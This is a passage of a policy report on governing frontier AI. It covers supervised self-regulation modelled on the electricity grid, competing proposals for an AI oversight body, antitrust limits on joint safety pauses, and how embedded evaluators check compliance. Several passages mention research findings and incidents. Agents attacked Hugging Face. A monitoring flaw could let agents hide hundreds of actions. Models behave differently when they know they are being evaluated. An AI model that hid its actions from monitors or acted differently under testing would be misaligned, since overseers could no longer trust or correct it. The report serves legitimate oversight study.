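In the electricity industry, a private body began with voluntary rules and later came under a supervising agency. Power companies share a connected grid, so a fault at one can cut off another's customers. After a blackout affected about 30 million people in 1965, the companies founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for running the grid. The council could press companies to follow its rules but could not fine those that refused.

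Voluntary cooperation became harder in the 1990s, when the government opened wholesale electricity to competition. A company that spent less on reliability could now undercut its neighbours. Expert panels recommended compulsory rules late in the decade, but Congress did not adopt them.

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's high-voltage power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the situation was. The failure spread across eight US states and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties.

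Congress did so in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which became the supervising agency, approved the first 83 standards in 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that choose to | Every owner, operator and user of the main grid |
| Who approves the rules | The industry | FERC |
| Penalty for a breach | Peer pressure | Initially up to $1 million per violation per day |
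| If a rule is missing | The industry may write one | FERC can order NERC to propose one |

The new penalties were enforced. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. The number of blackouts the change prevented is much harder to estimate. Failures on the scale of 2003 are so rare that two decades without a repeat could be partly luck, and the companies also bought better monitoring equipment, which may have helped.

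The case is still strong evidence against relying on shared risk alone. Few companies are as exposed to one another's mistakes as those on the same power grid. They also had a collective body, written rules and decades of practice, yet FirstEnergy neglected the trees near its power lines.

Compulsory rules also don't cover a risk until someone writes a rule for it. Cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against freezing. NERC published guidance, but no compulsory national standard for preparing plants for winter was in force when a worse freeze hit in February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and Texas officials counted 246 deaths. Frozen equipment at power plants and failures in the gas supply were leading causes of the outages. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards in August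 2021.

FERC can order NERC to address a subject, but Thomas points out that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would let an AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the private body failed. That seems wise, since ten years is a long time to wait for a missing rule and AI developers will face more unfamiliar dangers than electricity companies do.

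### Five designs for AI

There are several proposals for supervised self-regulation of AI, or for alternatives to it. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan on 14 July 2026, three weeks after Google's. Thomas has worked out the institutional details most fully. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to be able to stop a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can for an unsafe aircraft. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes licensing several competing private bodies.

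| Design | Who takes part | Who tests or audits | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Developers of frontier models | Outside auditors | No explicit power |
| Hassabis | Volunteers at first, later anyone distributing a frontier model in the US | The new body, with government help on national security | The body, once testing is compulsory |
| Thomas | Every frontier developer | The body's own staff | The body, subject to appeal |
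| Amodei | Every developer above a computing threshold | An agency or licensed private evaluators | The government |
| Ball | Developers that want protection from lawsuits | Whichever licensed body the developer chooses | Nobody, but the developer can lose its protection |

Google and Thomas would both begin by covering models trained with at least 10^26 operations and later switch to a measure of capability. Google would let either a government standards office or the FARO itself write the new measure. Thomas would have the supervising agency write it, because existing members would have an interest in where the threshold is set. Thomas's arrangement is better, given the fear that leading developers will use safety rules against companies that are catching up.

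The two also differ on what a developer must show. Under Google's plan, an auditor would check once a year whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Before each major release, the company would attest that it had complied. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit easily. Google expects the FARO to add common technical standards later, but Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as "voluntary" in a summary.

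Hassabis wants the new body to test models itself, roughly 30 days before release. Kahn reports broad support for the idea, including from Microsoft's chief executive and from David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence. Testing would be voluntary at first, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory. His request is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise take part while the tests were easy and withdraw when they became inconvenient.

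Thomas's tests would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have covered them. Amodei's list of subjects for compulsory testing covers some of the same dangers: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

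The methods for all of these tests are immature. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, because models change often. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies. FINRA has never had to protect secrets of that kind.

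### Boards and money

Thomas would have two or three more independent directors than industry directors. Developers would elect the industry directors jointly, so no firm would be guaranteed a seat. A new independent director would need majority support from both the independent and the industry directors. Thomas thinks this would produce people the industry respects. But it would also let the industry directors reject anyone they expected to be strict, which is a serious weakness in a body meant to restrain the industry.

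Hassabis and Google both expect the industry to pay. Nguyen and colleagues, like Cohere's chief executive, cite bond issuers paying for their own ratings as a warning. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers fund shared testing equipment, but would use only outside money to fund decisions about what counts as safe. They would also cover developers' funding and access to their models in the same multiyear agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

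Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 200 would cost about $200 million a year. If computing suppliers had relevant sales of a hypothetical $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 per cent would cover this. Because the suppliers would pay the levy, a developer that disliked an inspection could not respond by withholding its contribution.

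### Competing bodies and SB 813

Ball's plan would reward developers for meeting a licensed private body's standards instead of compelling them to do so. A developer that met the standards would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and the protection would not cover harm caused by its own internal systems. The private bodies would audit each participating developer once a year and compete with each other on cost and method.

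Competition could lead developers to choose the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke that body's licence, which would strip the protection from every developer it covered. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer and a lenient body saves it $10 million. Choosing the lenient body then loses money on average only if the yearly chance of losing the protection is more than 20 per cent. That is a high rate for a penalty that also falls on developers that did nothing wrong. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to use it if half the industry had chosen the same body.

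California's SB 813 began with a similar design. In a 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The value of this defence depends on how much a developer fears lawsuits, and one that expects courts to dismiss most claims would have little reason to apply.

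### Foreign and open-weight models

Compulsory membership prevents domestic developers from staying outside the body, but it doesn't cover foreign ones. Google wants governments to recognise each other's tests, so that a model approved in one country could be sold in another. Thomas considers this a good long-term answer, but in the meantime he would make foreign developers follow American rules without letting them vote. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only if the private body had certified it. This would work reasonably well for businesses, but he concedes that a determined individual could still access an uncertified model.

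Open-weight models need a different arrangement, because their developers may have no interest in paying for an American test. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test these models at public expense and keep a register of those it approves. To run one, a company would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Hassabis instead proposes giving the open-source community a voice on the board. Neither approach would stop someone from downloading a dangerous model and running it privately.

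### Private bodies and the Constitution

A body that can keep a product off the American market holds a power that normally belongs to the government. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give private parties coercive power without keeping public officials in charge.

FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary and let FINRA continue its other work. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

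Courts have disagreed about the powers of the private authority that regulates horse racing. In 2022 one appeals court objected that the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rule-making but rejected its enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider.

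The safest response for an AI body would be to let the supervising agency edit the rules and review any serious penalty before it takes effect. Under Thomas's plan, the agency would approve every rule and hear appeals. But the Alpine decision suggests that a right of appeal may not be enough if a developer has to withdraw its model while the appeal is pending.

Another objection, from Morgan (2026) in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, is that FINRA's officials hold executive power because they enforce federal law, but were not appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in the summer of 2026. If the courts accepted the argument, much of FINRA's present structure would be unlawful, and so would an AI body that copied that structure.

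Congress could answer Morgan by having an agency appoint the board. The SEC already does this for the private body that oversees company auditors. But Thomas wants an independent board because, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. His board would largely choose its own members, and only the board could remove them. This would protect it from political pressure but also make it vulnerable to Morgan's argument.

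Frazier would have private bodies write technical standards and run tests, while a federal agency would either keep the power to block a model or promptly review a private body's decision to block one. Several private bodies would each specialise in a subject, such as cybersecurity or biology, under an agency that knows that subject. This division of work makes the constitutional problem more manageable. Amodei's plan avoids much of the problem by giving the government the power to block models.

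This arrangement is likely to reduce speed, which was a main reason for using a private body. A general-purpose model might have to satisfy several of Frazier's bodies. If there were three, and each independently met its deadline 80 per cent of the time, all three would do so about 51 per cent of the time. Frazier wants Congress to set fixed deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

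All the compulsory versions need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust liability. The government could also buy AI only from companies that met the agreed standards. This approach would raise fewer constitutional problems because developers would join by choice, but a developer with little government business could stay out.

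## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Developers that choose to join a safety body are making an agreement with competitors, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what such agreements may contain. Common limits, fines for members that exceed them, and the exclusion of firms that won't join make a safety body binding, but they also make a cartel work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a joint pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

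### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If Anthropic decided this alone, Section 1 doesn't apply, even if its rivals later independently make similar decisions.

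Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they caused harm or had a good purpose. Price-fixing is the standard example, and courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output the same way. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit. The court then weighs the harm against the benefit.

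Which of these tests a court applies often decides the case. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save a pacing agreement that a court regarded as a bare restriction on output. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and each defendant is liable for the whole sum.

### Where courts have drawn the line

In the 1930s American dress designers had little legal protection against other firms copying their work. Their trade body, the Fashion Originators' Guild, organised a boycott of shops that sold copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books, and heavily fined members that supplied a boycotted shop. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against the Guild, partly because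 the Guild had set itself up as a private government with its own courts. The Court also upheld the commission's refusal to hear evidence about the damage that copying did.

An AI safety body that persuaded chip suppliers to boycott a developer would run a similar risk. Courts have since become more tolerant of milder exclusions. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a firm from a buying cooperative was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed.

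*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most awkward precedent for anyone defending a restraint on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition was too dangerous for their profession.

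Dario Amodei's case for pacing, that competition leaves too little time for safety work, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who hadn't bought the product. Developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that a common safety test promotes competition, because it helps buyers compare models whose safety they can't judge themselves. The rule of reason allows that kind of defence.

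The closest precedent for a common slowdown may be the National Association of Broadcasters' television code, which limited how many minutes of advertising a station could show in an hour and how often it could interrupt a programme. The code also barred commercials shorter than a minute from advertising two unrelated products. Viewers presumably liked fewer advertisements, but the Justice Department sued because the rules made advertising time scarcer and more expensive. In 1982 a federal judge held the rule on unrelated products illegal per se, without a trial. The limits on minutes and interruptions would have needed a trial, but the association settled and then abandoned the whole code, including programme standards that the government had not challenged. If AI developers put a common test and a common slowdown in one rulebook, a lawsuit against the slowdown could lead them to abandon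 the test as well.

Courts give more latitude to technical standards, which often help buyers. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows a limit to that latitude. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities write into law. When it considered approving plastic conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires), makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court let stand a damages award against Allied Tube, one of the steel makers.

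Allied Tube claimed the protection that American law gives to companies that lobby the government together. The Court held that this protection did not cover packing a private association's meeting. So developers can safely campaign together for an AI law, but the companies behind the Standards Authority would face a much greater risk of antitrust liability if they used their votes to set a threshold that covered a rival's product but not their own.

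### From shared warnings to a joint slowdown

These cases suggest a rough order of legal risk for the agreements that AI developers might make:

| Agreement | Closest comparison | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | Cybersecurity warnings | Lawful if the information is technical |
| Use common tests, but decide separately what to do about the results | Technical standards | Usually lawful if the process is fair |
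| Withhold any model that fails a test | Between a product standard and a limit on output | Uncertain |
| Limit training or set release dates jointly | The broadcasters' limits on advertising | Probably illegal without government authority |

Sharing threat information is the safest kind of agreement because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already addressed similar exchanges in cybersecurity. In a 2014 policy statement, the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signature of an attack, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can therefore exchange jailbreaks with little antitrust risk, but they need more care when sharing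 information about the abilities of unreleased models, which reveals something about each company's plans.

The hardest case is an agreement to withhold models that fail a test. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
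4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little antitrust risk but make no commitment. A formal agreement among them to pause could be illegal per se. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output.

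The third step, in which one developer's failure also stops work on similar models elsewhere, looks like the main legal weakness. A rule that nobody may sell a model that helps people build biological weapons resembles an ordinary product standard, because each developer can still sell as many safe models as it likes. But if a failure at OpenAI also stops Google's work, the rule restricts products that nobody has yet found dangerous. Developers could reduce the legal risk by testing the similar models immediately and pausing only those that fail. This would lose some safety margin, because a test may miss a danger already found in a similar model.

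The same problem is more severe for a joint limit on training, which would hold back every model above a certain size, or every release before a certain date, no matter how well the developer had tested it.

### The dispute over a waiver

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI did not think his company needed a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, most of which are probably lawful already, whereas Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress.

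Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission criticized the idea of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, antitrust officials in the Biden administration, thought existing law was adequate. Kanter argued that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

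The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern and referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. The department was also considering new guidance, but the companies may have wanted much more. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

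Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of paying customers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, mainly through the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

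The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement from those replies, none of which specified how much a company would slow down. They must also show that the slowdown harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly struggle to show which better model they had missed.

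Public statements can be risky even without an agreement, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude. In 2006 it obtained a settlement from Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told analysts on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do is also making a conditional offer to competitors, though its aim is safety rather than higher prices.

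### What has come out since October

Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on safety agreements between AI developers by early December. The closest step is a general revision of their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as under way in July, and in several submissions commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI laboratories.

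The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it doesn't help rivals that want to know what they may agree. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance is for prosecutors judging a company's own compliance programme, and it covers matters such as independent testing and limits on what an automated system may do.

The signatories of the White House accord of 29 September promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the accord does not settle what competition law allows them to agree, because official encouragement is not a defence by itself. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity because they had not obtained it through the procedure Congress had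 set.

### Routes to legal certainty

Companies that want more than encouragement have four main options:

| Route | What it gives | Could it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intention to sue or not | In theory, but approval is unlikely |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No |
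| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Possibly |
| New statute | Whatever protection Congress chooses | Yes |

Companies can request a business review letter from the Justice Department by describing a plan before they carry it out. The department replies with its current enforcement intentions, which it can later change. In 2014 it used such a letter to clear TruSTAR, a platform on which companies planned to share information about cyberattacks. A letter may influence a judge, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

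The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began as a 1984 law to encourage joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for actual damages. Developers could use the act to build tests or study safeguards together. It doesn't protect most agreements about what members sell, or restrictions on their other research, so it doesn't cover a limit on training.

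A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open and balanced, and offer due process and appeals. The Standards Authority might qualify if it had a broad membership and a fair procedure, but its three founders could still face triple damages for their own conduct.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, so one proposal for a supervised AI body would use it until Congress acts. The president must find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition or without any agreement. Officials supervise the meetings, and the companies have a defence only for actions within the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to let competing firms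 coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI slowdown would stretch that precedent because it would delay products, while the pandemic agreement aimed to get more goods to hospitals.

A statute would be the surest route. Felstead argues that if a law required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law could also set the pace of development directly. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November that suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build its successor.

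Congress could also leave the rules to a private body and have an agency supervise it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the stock exchanges' fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to review them. But in 1963 it had ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. At the time, the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. A safety body that wants to exclude a developer should therefore give it a hearing, and an agency should be able to overturn the body's decision.

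In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view among the antitrust experts on the panel was that developers need no exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert suggested that the agencies reply promptly to requests for business review letters. Another feared that Congress would write rules that the technology would soon make obsolete.

### The European Union

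EU law is more explicit about slowing technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

However, Article 101 exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted both the environmental benefit and the savings on electricity bills. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier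 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also quotes an EU regulation that favours joint research between firms with complementary skills.

An agreement not to release models that fail a common test resembles the washing-machine agreement and might well qualify. A general cap on training would be much harder to justify, because it would also delay models that could pass the test.

### Whether the law or the fear of it is the obstacle

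Antitrust law has not stopped developers from cooperating on the easier subjects. They share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a joint working group for months without an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

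Fear of being sued could still deter companies from an agreement that a court would eventually uphold. If 20 million subscribers claimed to have lost $2 a month each because of a year-long agreement, their claimed losses would total $480 million, or $1.44 billion once damages are tripled. Even with a 5 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost would be $72 million before legal fees. The companies would bear that risk, while much of the benefit of safer models would go to other people.

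Enforcement can also depend on politics. In 2019 the first Trump administration's Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the administration wanted. It dropped the investigation about five months after it became public. AI developers that agreed on a rule the president disliked might fear a similar investigation. Guidance would reduce this fear for common tests, but it would do less to reduce the fear of private lawsuits.

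The law itself is the obstacle to a joint limit on training or release dates. The per se rule and *Professional Engineers* give company lawyers sound reasons to advise against such a limit, and friendly meetings at the Justice Department don't change the rule or the precedent. Only a statute or a properly authorised voluntary agreement would reliably protect developers.

A letter from the Justice Department could make the most difference to the agreement to withhold models that fail a test. Developers can ask for one without waiting for Congress. To apply, they would have to write down which tests they would use, what would count as a failure and what each of them would then do. This would also show how much restriction they were prepared to accept.

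## How a body finds out whether members comply

If developers agree not to release any model that fails a test, they still need to know whether each of them ran the test, and ran it on the model it later released. Outsiders can check some kinds of rule much more easily than others.

| Rule | What the body has to observe | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Which tests the developer ran, on which version, and what it did about the results | The release date, and how the released model behaves when they test it themselves |
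| Internal use of models | What unreleased models are doing, with what permissions and monitoring | Almost nothing, unless a model reaches someone else's systems |
| Security | Who can copy a model's trained parameters, and whether anyone has tried | Weak points in public-facing systems |
| Incident reports | Logs, alerts and messages that show what happened and when staff noticed | Incidents with a victim outside the company |
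| Training runs | How much computing each run used, and when | The rough size of data centres, but not what runs in them |

An inspector with access to a developer's computing records can estimate the largest training run the developer could have hidden on its own chips. Suppose those chips can do 100 units of work in a month, and the inspector can confirm what 90 of them were for. An undeclared training run on those chips can have used at most 10 units that month. The inspector doesn't need to know the model's design, but does need to know about any chips the developer rents elsewhere.

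Internal use is harder to check because the developer controls the machines that would do the monitoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 technical methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on how models run after training. Fifteen already had commercial components in use, but they were ready only if the company running the model cooperated.

### Four methods compared

| Method | Access | Independence | Cost | What it misses |
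|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Complete, but the developer decides what to disclose | None | Lowest | Whatever the developer omits or hasn't noticed |
| Test of a submitted model | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Fairly high if the tester chooses the tests | Moderate | Internal use, and any later change to the model |
| Periodic audit of the company | Documents, systems and staff for a few weeks | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | High | Events between audits that left no record |
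| Evaluators embedded in the company | Continuing access close to an employee's | At risk if they depend on the developer's goodwill | Highest | Whatever the contract excludes |

A self-report is more useful if an outsider reviews it. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that argument using unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

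Tests of a submitted model work better if the developer can't prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, so it could not train a model to pass the tests. An inspector can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file and later compare it with the model the developer is running. But *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour, so a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing.

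The pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to a common inspection of competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text those models write while reasoning. Meta took part even though it opposes common standards, so it may accept an outside inspector more readily than a common rule.

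The assessment covered one month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. Evaluators who stay inside the company can follow those changes. Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, a team of six would cost $6 million a year, and teams at six developers would cost $36 million, which is a lot for a non-profit but very little for the developers.

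### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Under the plan in Dario Amodei's September essay, as Holland & Knight describes it, embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess its models independently. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or decline to renew the contract.

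Anthropic has done the most to carry out the plan. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

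Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

With deep access to Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so readers could not check much of the reasoning.

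### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI began with a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. They worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

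On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
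| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful studies by competent organisations, but they fall well short of the access Sam Altman promised in September. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a safety body would most need an evaluator to do.

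The assessors also have limited contact with staff. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reposted from NPR, quotes a researcher complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can often approve members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

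Employees may be reluctant to talk to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, a body that relies on interviews would need a rule protecting employees who speak to its inspectors.

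By early December, METR had published findings from deep access to Anthropic, while OpenAI's new assessors had only begun. Counted from the announcements, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December at the earliest and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Google, Meta and xAI had made a much looser commitment, promising external auditors under the White House accord.

### Four levels of assurance

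Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table describes each level and applies it to a hypothetical rule requiring a safety body's members to report every serious incident within 72 hours.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, as in the best current practice | The reports that the company filed were on time, by its own records |
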